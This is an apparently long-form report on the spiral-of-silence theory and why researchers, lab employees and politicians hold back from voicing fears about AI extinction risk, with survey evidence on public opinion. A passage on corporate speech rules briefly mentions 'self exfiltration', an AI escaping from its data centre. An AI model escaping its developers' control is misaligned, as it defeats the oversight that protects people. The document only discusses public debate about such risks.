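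They concluded that the relationship was stronger and more robust than researchers had thought, but it is still weak. If half of a population feels outnumbered and half of the whole population speaks, a correlation of 0.10 means that 45% of those who feel outnumbered speak, against 55% of the rest. In the town with a 60% majority for A, even if all of A's supporters wrongly believed they were outnumbered and spoke at the lower rate, about 55% of the opinions people heard would still favor A. A's supporters would have a good chance of noticing their mistake, and no spiral would follow.

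The effect was much larger, at 0.34, when people talked with family, friends or neighbours about "obtrusive" issues, which are those they encounter directly, such as unemployment for somebody who has just lost a job. By the same arithmetic, a correlation of 0.34 means 33% of those who feel outnumbered speak, compared with 67% of the rest. A's supporters would then account for only about 42% of what people hear, so their false impression that they are outnumbered could sustain itself. A spiral is therefore quite possible in some settings, though the average study gives little reason to expect one.

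Critics have suggested that the average is low because of how researchers measure speech. Most studies, like Noelle-Neumann's, ask whether people would speak in an imaginary situation. Respondents don't risk losing friends by answering, so the question may not arouse the fear that the theory is about. They may also think they are braver than they are. If so, these studies understate how much people hold back. But this remains a conjecture until researchers observe real behaviour, and Matthes and colleagues found no sign that the result depended on a study's design or measurements.

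### Colleagues, friends and Reddit

Noelle-Neumann asked people what most West Germans thought, but someone deciding whether to speak at dinner probably cares more about the others at the table. Pew Research Center's *Social Media and the ‘Spiral of Silence’* (2014) covers several audiences. Pew surveyed 1,801 American adults in 2013, soon after Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, revealed that the US government was collecting phone and email records on a large scale. The country was almost evenly divided on whether the leaks served the public interest, so neither side had an obvious national majority to fear.

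People were more willing to discuss the leaks when they thought those present agreed with them. The difference was greatest at work, where perceived agreement multiplied the odds of being willing to speak by 2.92, compared with 1.91 on Facebook, 1.90 at a family dinner and 1.42 with friends in a restaurant. Pew's summary describes people as about three times "more likely" to speak at work, which overstates the result because odds are not probabilities. If 50% of people would speak when they didn't think their colleagues agreed, odds 2.92 times as high mean that about 74% would speak when they did, or roughly one and a half times as many. At those rates, a 60% majority who thought they were outnumbered would produce about as many speakers as a 40% minority who thought their colleagues agreed with them.

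These results differ from those of Matthes and colleagues, who found the largest effect among family, friends and neighbours. But their figure applied only to obtrusive issues, which people experience directly, and few Americans could notice the government collecting their phone records. People may also have more to lose by disagreeing with coworkers, whom they did not choose and cannot easily avoid.

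Pew found little sign that social media gave people with unpopular views a place to speak, as some of the people who built it had hoped. While 86% of Americans were willing to discuss the leaks in person, only 42% of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about them. Of those who would not talk in person, 0.3% would post. The silencing effect was also no weaker online in the pooled studies.

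*Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2026) looked for opinions that members of Reddit discussion groups hold but don't post. Because reading posts would not reveal these opinions, the researchers surveyed active members about contentious political topics generated with a language model. Members were asked whether the topics were relevant and acceptable in their group, which side they privately took, what they thought most of the group believed, and how likely they were to post their view. The final sample contained 439 answers from 58 people in twelve groups.

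People rated themselves likely to post their view in 28% of cases when they thought most members did not share it, and in about half when they thought most members agreed. As in Noelle-Neumann's train test, people who felt supported were nearly twice as likely to say they would speak, a difference that could in principle make a 60% majority look like a minority. But the sample was small, the questions were again hypothetical, and the researchers do not claim that feeling outnumbered caused the silence.

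They also compared members' politics with the content shared on r/politics, a very large subreddit for US news. Liberal-leaning posts made up 74.4% of shared content, although only 58.6% of active members described themselves as liberal. This gap could arise because conservatives keep quiet, but it could also arise because a few liberals post a great deal.

People were more willing to post minority views in groups they considered diverse, and less willing in groups whose moderators removed more submissions. The researchers had expected strict moderation to make people feel safer. They suggest that members who see posts removed may worry that theirs will be too, especially if nobody explains the removals.

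### Silence for other reasons

About half of the Reddit answers from people who felt they were in the majority also favored silence. Roughly two-thirds of the silence among people who felt outnumbered would therefore probably have occurred without that feeling. Most members of online groups read without posting, and some see no point in repeating what others have already written. In the Snowden survey, people who felt well informed, held strong opinions or found the story very interesting were more willing to talk. Pew did not ask those who were unwilling for their reasons.

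Reddit users can also approve of a comment anonymously by upvoting it. Participants were likely to upvote 83% of their views that they thought most of the group shared, but only 65% of those they thought unpopular. Fear of isolation doesn't explain this gap well, because nobody can see who upvoted. Zhao and colleagues point out that members may think a view few others hold is less worth the group's attention. The gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for other differences between people and groups, so it may be partly chance.

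Some people are also more cautious than others, whatever the subject. In 2005, Hayes, Glynn and Shanahan developed a questionnaire to measure how readily a person hides an opinion from an audience that seems to disagree. According to Heterodox Academy, when people are asked why they keep their opinions to themselves, they often mention social consequences ahead of government punishment.

Fear of speaking appears to have become common in the United States. In *Self-censorship and the ‘spiral of silence’*, Gibson (2025) reports his 2022 survey of about 1,500 Americans, in which 45% worried about expressing their views to their immediate family and 62% about speaking publicly in their community. The share who did not feel free to express themselves was three to four times as high as in the McCarthy era. These figures do not directly test the spiral of silence, because they measure worry rather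 than silence, and people who believe they are in the majority may worry too.

Gibson also describes a different way the spiral can start. Someone voices an opinion, and a determined minority attacks them for it, perhaps by insulting them or ending friendships. The speaker decides that it was not worth the trouble and keeps quiet next time. Others with the same opinion then hear less support for it, until they believe they are outnumbered even if they are not. Gibson thinks this happens only on issues where some group is committed enough to attack people like this.

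If Gibson is right, the number of people who disagree may matter less than how unpleasant a few of them are. For example, a handful of prominent colleagues could keep a scientist from talking about extinction if they were sure to mock anyone who did, even without a hostile majority. In Noelle-Neumann's version, the scientist would have to believe that general opinion is against them or moving that way.

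### Looking for the spiral over time

The theory predicts that one side will grow louder over time while the other grows quieter. A difference in willingness to speak at a single moment can't show this, and few studies have followed people for long enough. *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence* (Matthes, 2015) is an exception. It used a survey that questioned the same people three times about unemployment. Changes in how much support they saw for their opinion went together with changes in how much they expressed it, as the theory predicts. However, the pooled studies later found the largest effects on issues of this kind, so the result may not carry over to more remote subjects.

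Thurre and colleagues attempted a much larger test, with 195,194 respondents in 15 European countries between 2002 and 2016. They counted who had signed a petition, displayed a campaign badge or sticker, or joined a demonstration in the past year, rather than asking what people would do on a train. They wanted to know whether the rise of right-wing populist parties had silenced people who favoured immigration and the European Union, or whether older norms of tolerance had silenced the populists' supporters.

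At any one time, people who favoured immigration were more outspoken than its opponents in all 15 countries. Over the years, supporters became less outspoken relative to opponents in France, Ireland and Switzerland, and more outspoken in Germany, Hungary, Poland and the United Kingdom. The other eight countries showed no clear trend. French data from a single point in time would have suggested that opponents were holding back, even though supporters were becoming quieter relative to them.

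The researchers generously count all seven countries as cases of the spiral, but only in Germany did one side become more outspoken while the other became less so. In France and Switzerland, supporters of immigration went quieter but opponents did not speak up more, and in Ireland only strong opponents changed. The survey did not record what the petitions and demonstrations were about, so someone who marched for higher pensions would have counted as speaking out on immigration. It also did not ask people what they thought others believed. The study improves on the train test by measuring real behaviour, but it cannot show that feeling outnumbered caused the changes in that behaviour.

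The study identified likely members of the hard core in advance and found that they were not consistently more outspoken than other people.

### Applying the theory to AI risk

No published study appears to have tested the spiral of silence on opinions about AI risk. *The Spiral of Silence Theory in the Digital Age* (2026), a review of research from 2005 to 2025, mentions AI only as a new area for research. Applying the theory to AI risk therefore means extrapolating from research on other issues.

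Those other issues suggest that the effect is fairly small among the general public. Extinction is about the least obtrusive issue possible, since nobody has experienced it. A worried person who never brings it up may fear seeming odd, or may have more pressing things to talk about. Either could explain the quiet of 2024 and 2025, and we can't tell which from polls that record only how many people are worried.

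Researchers and lab employees, by contrast, work on AI every day, and the people who might disapprove of their views are colleagues, the audience that made the most difference in Pew's survey. Bostrom's account of academics who avoided the subject for fear of being mistaken for cranks fits the theory well. In labs where talk of extinction is ordinary, the theory predicts instead that people who doubt the danger will stay quiet.

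Noelle-Neumann's theory predicts that people who expect their view to spread will speak up even while they are a small minority. This may help explain why some people spoke about AI risk for decades with so little support. Someone who expects AI to become far more capable can also expect others to start worrying when it does, though Soares was too optimistic in 2025 about how soon this would happen.

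## Why do people who worry about AI hold back from saying so?

Some people who worry about AI keep quiet because they fear isolation. Others have financial or tactical reasons, or dislike slogans, and these can keep people quiet even when they don't feel outnumbered. A change that removes one reason may not affect another. An engineer who is afraid of looking foolish may speak up once a few colleagues have, but those colleagues' example won't help someone whose contract forbids criticism.

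Most of the evidence comes from people explaining their own silence or their friends' silence. It shows that each reason they give exists, but not how common it is. Many of these people will say in public that AI could be dangerous, but not that they would like governments to stop it.

### Losing face

*Safety researchers should take a public stance* (Buteau and Bagiński, 2025) is an appeal to lab employees who would privately prefer a ban on the most advanced AI. The essay appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worried about AI risk meet. It includes a dialogue that Buteau based on private conversations with friends. He asks a friend at a lab to say publicly that an international agreement would be better than a race, and the friend replies, "I don't think you understand how much face I'd lose with my colleagues."

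Buteau answers that it makes no sense to judge someone's loyalty by this request, because asking for a rule that binds every company is kinder to an employer than asking it to slow down alone. The friend accepts the logic but still expects colleagues to react badly, and then mentions the possibility of being fired.

Buteau wrote both parts, so the dialogue is weak evidence of what his friends think. But in the comments, someone who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind described a similar "vague miasma of fear" about talking publicly. At one point this person hardly cared whether they stayed at OpenAI, yet still feared making people angry enough to fire them. Looking back, they often could find nothing specific worth fearing.

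The social penalty for speaking up seems to vary between labs. An Anthropic employee who favoured a decades-long global moratorium told Buteau and Bagiński that they regularly said such things at work and suffered little for it socially, but did not expect the same to be true elsewhere.

### Jobs, equity and permission to speak

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, and the agreement barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused to sign, although he estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the story appeared, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The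 company dropped the terms and told former employees it would not enforce them.

A few weeks later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked labs to give up such agreements, create an anonymous channel for concerns, tolerate open criticism, and protect employees who go public after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly cover illegal conduct, while many of the dangers of AI involve nothing illegal. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

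Lawmakers have since met some of these demands. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to their managers, but it covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety incidents. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The European Union's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal law that would protect people who report substantial dangers from AI, even if the company had broken no law.

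These measures help an engineer who knows that her employer has hidden a failed safety test. They help much less if she only thinks the AI race is reckless and wants to say so on a podcast, because sharing that opinion doesn't expose any wrongdoing.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replying to Buteau and Bagiński, described how large companies usually control what their staff say publicly about such concerns. Staff may give interviews as long as the company trusts them not to produce an embarrassing headline, and the press office often insists on the right to edit podcasts. He thought that employees who called the AI race insane would probably lose permission to give interviews, and would risk dismissal only if they repeatedly ignored instructions. Speakers can also hide an alarming idea in jargon, such as "self exfiltration" for an AI escaping from the data centre.

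He considered this normal corporate behaviour and thought audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind. Soares, who argued with him at length, replied that listeners hear a cheerful safety researcher and conclude that the scientists have things under control. The rules may be normal for a large company and still mislead the public more than usual, because few companies employ people who think their product might kill everyone.

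Money can also discourage people from speaking out, even without any threat or rule. Many lab employees own equity, and a ban on superintelligence would probably reduce its value. People who quit before speaking out, as Hinton did in 2023 and Jacob Coxon did in 2026, no longer answer to the press office, but they usually lose their salary.

### Saving influence for later

The DeepMind researcher chose not to campaign mainly for tactical reasons. He did not think a ban was politically realistic, and he argued that supporting one publicly would either go unnoticed or irritate people inside the lab. Senior managers might then see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and be harder to persuade to adopt safer methods. He also doubted that a few more voices would matter when Hinton had already spoken, and he guessed that fewer than 50 of the lab's thousands of employees would join in.

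Soares agreed that 50 might be hard to reach, but thought even a dozen respected people at one lab could make it easier for their colleagues to say the same, and perhaps eventually for the head of the lab. The two disagreed less than it seemed, since both liked the idea of employees making the case internally, where it would cause less trouble. An employee who says nothing in public may be arguing hard in a company chat channel.

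It is difficult to check whether an employee is influencing a lab from the inside. Someone who has quietly prevented a bad decision can rarely prove it, and someone who has achieved nothing can always say that the important moment hasn't come yet. Buteau and Bagiński warn that people who join a lab to change it may slowly adapt to it instead. They suggest that recruits ask themselves beforehand how surprised they would be to end up just getting along.

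Other people keep quiet because they fear crying wolf. If experts warn of extinction and ten years pass without a disaster, the public may remember a false alarm just as the danger becomes acute. One researcher who had signed the 2023 pause letter said in the same discussion that the letter now seemed premature. The researcher feared that early calls would use up political will, and preferred to wait for stronger evidence that AI systems were misaligned. By then, AI might also be able to do some of the safety research during a pause.

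This is a good reason to avoid naming a date, but a weaker one for saying nothing. As one of the essay's authors replied, the 2023 statement on extinction gave no date and didn't ask for an immediate pause, so it is as usable now as when it came out.

Raising alarm can also have consequences the speaker never wanted. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses a violent attack that some opponents of AI celebrated and AI safety groups condemned. It suggests that such violence may have been foreseeable once a small technical community frightened people without first building a broad movement to turn their fear into political action. One attack is weak evidence for that, but a cautious person who reads about it might well hesitate to speak out.

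### Agreeing with a statement but refusing to sign

After the LessWrong essay, Buteau and others privately circulated a short statement supporting a ban on superintelligence. They sent it to people who had done AI safety research, mostly outside the leading labs. Some agreed with it but would not sign, and the organisers published these people's objections with their own replies.

| Objection | Organisers' reply |
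|---|---|
| I already speak publicly. | A signature adds to the effect and takes little effort. |
| A term is ambiguous, or I would word it differently. | Everyone prefers their own wording. You can sign and publish your own version too. |
| It should mention my particular concern. | Each addition would put off other signers. |
| It doesn't quite match my view. | This is a good reason not to sign, but consider whether the difference outweighs the benefit. |
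| Policy is different from stating facts. | Policymakers need clear signals from experts, and silence is not neutral. |
| I don't support a permanent ban, or one with no way to lift it. | No ban is permanent. A scientific consensus and public support could lift it, though perhaps too late. |
| Superintelligence is too tempting for governments to give up. | People could have said the same of human cloning. |
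| I don't want to expose myself. | Sign on condition that enough others do. |
| I'm not really an expert. | Give your actual role and let readers judge. |
| We should save our political capital, perhaps until a catastrophe. | Silence leaves the public confused, and a crisis is useful only to people who have prepared for it. |

The organisers did not report how many people gave each reason. Those who refused may also have given reasons that flattered them, because criticising a sentence is more comfortable than admitting to fear of one's colleagues. However, most of these researchers did not work at a leading lab, so they had less to fear from an employer than Buteau's friends did.

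Many of the objections reflect a concern for accuracy. Researchers are trained to qualify their claims, and a sentence short enough for a newspaper leaves out the qualifications, so it is easily misread. For example, an OpenAI employee wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to keep it from killing everyone "seems really bad", and that he wished people could coordinate to avoid it. Some readers of Buteau and Bagiński took this as support for stopping the race now. The DeepMind researcher thought it committed the writer to almost nothing, because even someone who expects scientists to solve the problem in time could agree with it.

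A critic of the organisers suggested that they could have asked researchers what they were willing to sign and drafted the statement from the answers, instead of writing it first and then asking for signatures. This would have dealt with complaints about wording, but it might have made the statement blander.

Experts' reluctance to endorse a policy is harder to answer. A computer scientist may know a lot about why a model behaves badly but little about whether China would respect a treaty. The organisers replied that experts don't have to decide when a pause should start, only whether stopping would be better than racing. But that comparison depends on how a ban would work, which is partly a political question. The 2023 statement on extinction avoided most of this problem by asking only that governments treat the risk as a priority.

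### Soares's case for speaking bluntly

In his 2025 essay for MIRI, Soares told people worried about AI to say what they believe, "loudly and often". He argued first that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment, so a person who mentions extinction as if it were shameful teaches others to treat it that way. He thought speakers could instead talk with confidence because Nobel laureates and the heads of labs share the concern.

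He also argued that milder messages backfire, because people notice when someone's proposals don't fit their stated fears. Asking companies for an annual report looks odd if you believe that everyone is going to die. He called this caution cowardice, but made clear that he meant softening the content of a message, not being polite, since a person can politely tell a senator that superintelligence might kill everyone.

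His evidence was the warm reception of his book before publication. The answers from national security professionals are the most useful part, because he counted them. He relied on memory for the rest, and could not recall any failed approach to people he knew slightly. He added that there had probably been a few, because the table he and Yudkowsky kept of their attempts had "quickly devolved into chaos".

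The private praise from elected officials is harder to interpret. Some may have agreed with the book but feared the consequences of saying so publicly, which would make them examples of the silence Soares wanted to end. Others may have been polite, since an official risks nothing by giving a compliment he expects no one to repeat. Soares mentions that people have told him officials probably just say what they think their supporters want to hear.

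Even if all the praise was sincere, it would not show that bluntness works better than caution, because nobody sent the same people a milder book for comparison. A proper test would randomly assign congressional staff to a blunt or a cautious briefing, then compare what each group did in response.

Soares was urging people to be honest, but other safety researchers objected that his advice could lead some to overstate their views. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% may think that many ways of stopping AI would make matters worse, so a plain demand to stop would go further than their real opinion. One critic compared such a demand to the confident argument of some Iranians that the Shah's regime had to end, when so much depended on what would replace it. Another warned that people dislike hearing a disputed claim presented as obvious. Soares answered that he did not want anyone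 to feign certainty or condescend. He thought that people with very different estimates could still agree that the current race was reckless, and should start there.

### One veto, two lessons

Soares had already disagreed with a friend who helped draft SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised the drafters to say explicitly that AI threatened human extinction and to include rules strong enough to prevent it. They chose a more modest approach, and the legislature weakened the bill before passing it. In his account for MIRI, Soares says the final bill more or less required companies to file annual safety reports. This understates the bill, which would also have required developers to pay for outside audits and be able to shut down their models.

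The friend thought the veto proved Soares wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have become law. Soares thought the bill had failed because it was too timid. He pointed out that Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance had cited China and competition when they objected to AI regulation. He took this to mean that politicians had seen an ordinary dispute about a young industry, because nobody had told them clearly that lives were at stake.

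Suppose the bill had a 70% chance of failing under both the friend's theory and Soares's. Its failure would then give a neutral observer no reason to shift towards either one. Soares wrote that the evidence did not favour either view. To test them against each other, one would have to know what would have happened to a milder bill and to a blunter one.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, also wrote the milder bill, SB 53, which relied mainly on publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. Newsom signed it a year after vetoing SB 1047. This supports the friend's view, though not conclusively, because AI and the politics around it had changed in the meantime and nobody has tried the blunter bill.

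The two were also partly arguing about different goals. When other researchers objected that a stronger bill would have lost votes, Soares said he remembered telling the drafters much the same, though he allowed that this could be hindsight. He had wanted the bill to change how people talked about AI, and thought a modest bill led them to believe the problem was modest. Neither the governor's signature nor the later success of the book's endorsements can settle whether he was right. The endorsements surprised the friend, who pointed out that bluntness working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

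### Candidates and the industry's money

Politicians have most of the same reasons to stay silent, and they also have to win elections. Before the November 2026 midterms, the AI industry gave candidates for Congress a new reason to be careful.

In August 2025 the president of OpenAI and some of the company's investors funded Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. By the following April it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Leading the Future follows the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that punished critics and rewarded allies in both parties in 2024. A former Fairshake adviser helps run Leading the Future, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*.

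Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law, became a warning to others when he ran for Congress. The political network Leading the Future called him the "puppet of an extreme movement", according to the Financial Times' *Democrats fear Big Tech lobby groups as AI fight looms*. A rival network, Public First, supports tighter rules and has received money from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) counted $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores.

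Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, told NOTUS that he wanted candidates to stop fearing that "the Death Star" would show up at their door if they even mentioned AI policy. Many candidates evidently still had that fear in September. *Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico report that strategists in three of the most competitive House races had privately advised Democratic candidates to avoid discussing AI regulation. The consultants expected a "tidal wave of spending" against anyone who raised it.

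The expected wave of spending had not arrived by late October, when Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He and the observers he interviewed think the industry had noticed how unpopular it was and retreated. Another possible explanation is that the threat had worked, since a group has no need to punish candidates who say nothing. Both may have happened in different districts. Axios had found in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone, so the consultants had little evidence that speaking about it would lose a candidate the election.

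Fear of being outnumbered cannot explain this silence. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, contrasts it with a Politico survey that asked more than 2,000 adults to imagine they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. 62% said they would stop developing it, including 55% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Wilkins's conclusion that an anti-AI candidate would crush a pro-AI one goes too far, because the question supplied the signs of danger and did not ask about voting. Still, candidates had little reason to think most voters would object to a warning. Their situation resembles Gibson's version of the spiral of silence, in which a small, determined group makes speaking unpleasant, though here the group does so by buying advertisements.

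Party politics gave Republicans and Democrats different reasons to hold back. Republicans who called for restraint had to contradict President Trump. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) summed up his approach to beating China as "Bigger, better, faster". Democrats had no agreed position to follow. Axios' *inside democrats ai division* (2026) described a party torn between a populist attack on technology billionaires and a friendlier approach to innovation.

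Some politicians have found data centres a safer subject than AI development itself. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause in AI development, likely Democratic candidates for president in 2028 avoided taking a position, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Midterm candidates from both parties were much readier to support a pause in building data centres. They included Mike Rogers, a Republican running for the Senate in Michigan, and Amy Acton, a Democrat running for governor of Ohio. A Fox News poll had found that 70% of voters opposed an AI data centre in their community. A candidate's support for a pause in building data centres does not show whether they also worry about extinction.

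Some Democrats began to speak up about AI before election day. In mid-September, the Associated Press' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (2026) described possible presidential candidates hurrying to address the danger. Curi (2026), in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*, reported in the last week of October that Democrats were spending $4 million on advertisements about AI in four swing House districts. The industry had raised far more, but the spending shows that some strategists had come to see AI as an issue to campaign on instead of one to avoid.

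### Honest disagreement and pressure to exaggerate

Some researchers stay quiet because they don't hold the views others expect them to admit to, rather than because they are afraid. An OpenAI employee who replied to Buteau and Bagiński called existential risk very much worth worrying about, but thought the odds of superintelligence killing or disempowering people in the next few decades were "tiny", and opposed a pause because it would deprive people of AI's benefits. Another commenter also rejected a ban but defended a colleague's right to call for one. The DeepMind researcher asked readers to consider that he might disagree with them before they concluded that he was corrupt.

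Others give the subject low priority, as the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues suggests. Someone who works on medical imaging may think extinction is possible but never mention it, for the same reason that most people rarely mention asteroids.

Among people who are deeply worried about AI, social pressure can favor speaking out instead of holding back. Buteau and Bagiński asked their community to praise lab employees who speak out and to be "deeply skeptical of the motives" of those who join a lab without doing so. One commenter took this as an attempted threat. Another predicted that such a norm would lead people to push researchers into extreme statements. Buteau and Bagiński answered that they did not want anyone to profess a belief they didn't hold, and that nobody is owed respect or friendship. That is true, but a young researcher whose friends are all in this community might find it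 safer to sound more alarmed than she is. In a separate argument about Soares's essay, one participant urged people to call those who work in the AI industry evil, and others objected.

People who criticise AI for other reasons have also lost their jobs over it. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, co-wrote a paper about the bias, environmental harm and exaggerated abilities of large language models. Google asked her to withdraw it or remove the names of its employees. She set conditions for doing so and said she would arrange to leave if Google didn't meet them. Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru says it fired her. Two months later Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

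"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper at the centre of the dispute over Gebru's departure, warned that companies were building ever larger models without enough thought for the people they might harm. It did not warn of extinction, but an employee who watched the dispute could reasonably have concluded that any public criticism of the company's main technology was dangerous.

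## What do surveys show that people believe about AI risk?

People may tell a pollster about fears they won't voice in front of their colleagues. About half of Americans say they are more concerned than excited about AI. Between a quarter and three-quarters express some fear that it could end humanity, depending on the question, but very few count AI among the issues that matter most to them. AI researchers are more optimistic than the public about AI in general, and they can appear either worried about extinction or indifferent to it, depending on how they are asked.

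### General worry in the United States

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
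| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT became popular. Concern then stayed level overall but kept rising among adults under 30 through 2024 and 2025, while governments were losing interest in AI safety. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) points out that in 2021 Pew defined AI for respondents and called it "artificial intelligence computer programs". The results for 2021 and 2022 are nearly identical, so the change in wording probably mattered little.

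Roser, writing for the website Our World in Data, compared Pew's latest survey with four others from 2026, by Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. The five surveys covered about 12,000 adults, and all found more negative views than positive ones. But the size of the gap depended on which answers people could choose. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, 55% said more harm and 34% said more good, nearly four times Pew's 9%.

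The pollsters also disagree somewhat about the trend. Gallup (2026) reported that Americans' attitudes towards AI improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, while Pew's figures barely changed over the same period. Both found young adults becoming more sceptical.

### Asking about the end of humanity

Someone whose only worry about AI is its effect on their children's homework can tell Pew that they are more concerned than excited, so a pollster has to mention extinction to learn what people think about it.

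In April 2023, YouGov asked how concerned people were, if at all, that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned, although at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. By the end of 2024, only 36% were concerned about AI, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing website. YouGov (2025) found that concern had risen again since March of that year. Fear of extinction therefore seems to have dipped in 2024 and recovered, even though Pew's measure of general concern hardly changed.

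Other polls have asked different questions. A poll for the magazine The Argument, described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), asked voters whether extinction was likely. A national Quinnipiac University poll, reported in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?"

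| Poll | Date and sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023, 20,810 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov, in MarketingProfs | November–December 2024, 1,110 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% |
| YouGov | October 2025, adults | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, in Jain | May–June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
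| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026, adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Much of the difference between 27% and 73% probably comes from the wording. People can be very concerned about extinction without expecting it, even if they put the chance at only 2%. Quinnipiac's question also contains the words "future", "could" and "potentially", and each makes it easier to say yes.

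The Argument's 27% is closer to the share of people who expect extinction. It is hard to reconcile with YouGov's 53%, since both polls asked what was likely. People may have taken "destroy humanity" to include a collapse of civilisation that leaves survivors, and registered voters differ from adults as a whole, but neither explanation obviously explains a gap of 26 percentage points.

Some of those who fear for human survival are thinking of humans misusing AI rather than AI escaping control. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

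The timing may also have mattered, since Quinnipiac published its poll on 30 September, after a month of public warnings from AI researchers. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported similar alarm in a Politico poll from mid-September. However, 53% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March. If the warnings changed people's minds, they changed them about extinction rather than about AI in general.

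Another YouGov survey from 2026 gives a reason for caution about all these figures. In it, 41% of respondents were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. AI is a technology, so if people were reporting settled beliefs, at least as many would be concerned about a technology as about AI, but Quinnipiac's figure for AI was 73%. Events between the polls may account for part of the difference, but many people have probably never considered the question and work out an answer on the spot. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll commissioned by a group that campaigns on the issue, found that Americans' knowledge of AI was broad but not deep.

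Answers about policy are more consistent. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted US companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these delayed development. In the AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% said AI was developing too fast. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat et al., 2025) found that support for regulation was already broad in a 2023 national survey, especially among people who trusted the government. People who trusted AI companies were less supportive, but only 24% of Quinnipiac's respondents had some or a lot of trust in the companies' leaders.

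### Parties and countries

American liberals and conservatives used to be about equally concerned that AI could cause human extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

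Most of this partisan split may be recent. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was not a polarised issue. Less than a year later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Pew found a narrower gap on a different question, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited about AI. President Trump's enthusiasm for AI is a possible cause of the split, but these polls did not test it.

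People in most other countries seem to like AI more than Americans do. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* describes Americans as pessimistic about AI, though much of the world thinks they lead in it. Most Americans said AI's effect on society today was mixed, while 35% said it was negative and 10% said it was positive.

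People can feel good about AI and still worry about it. Pew also surveyed 37 countries in 2026, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports widespread pessimism about AI's effects on work and inequality. None of these international results is about extinction. GovAI's review of earlier research, *What does the public think about AI?*, warned against generalising from the American and British studies that dominate the field.

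### Why a common fear has so little political weight

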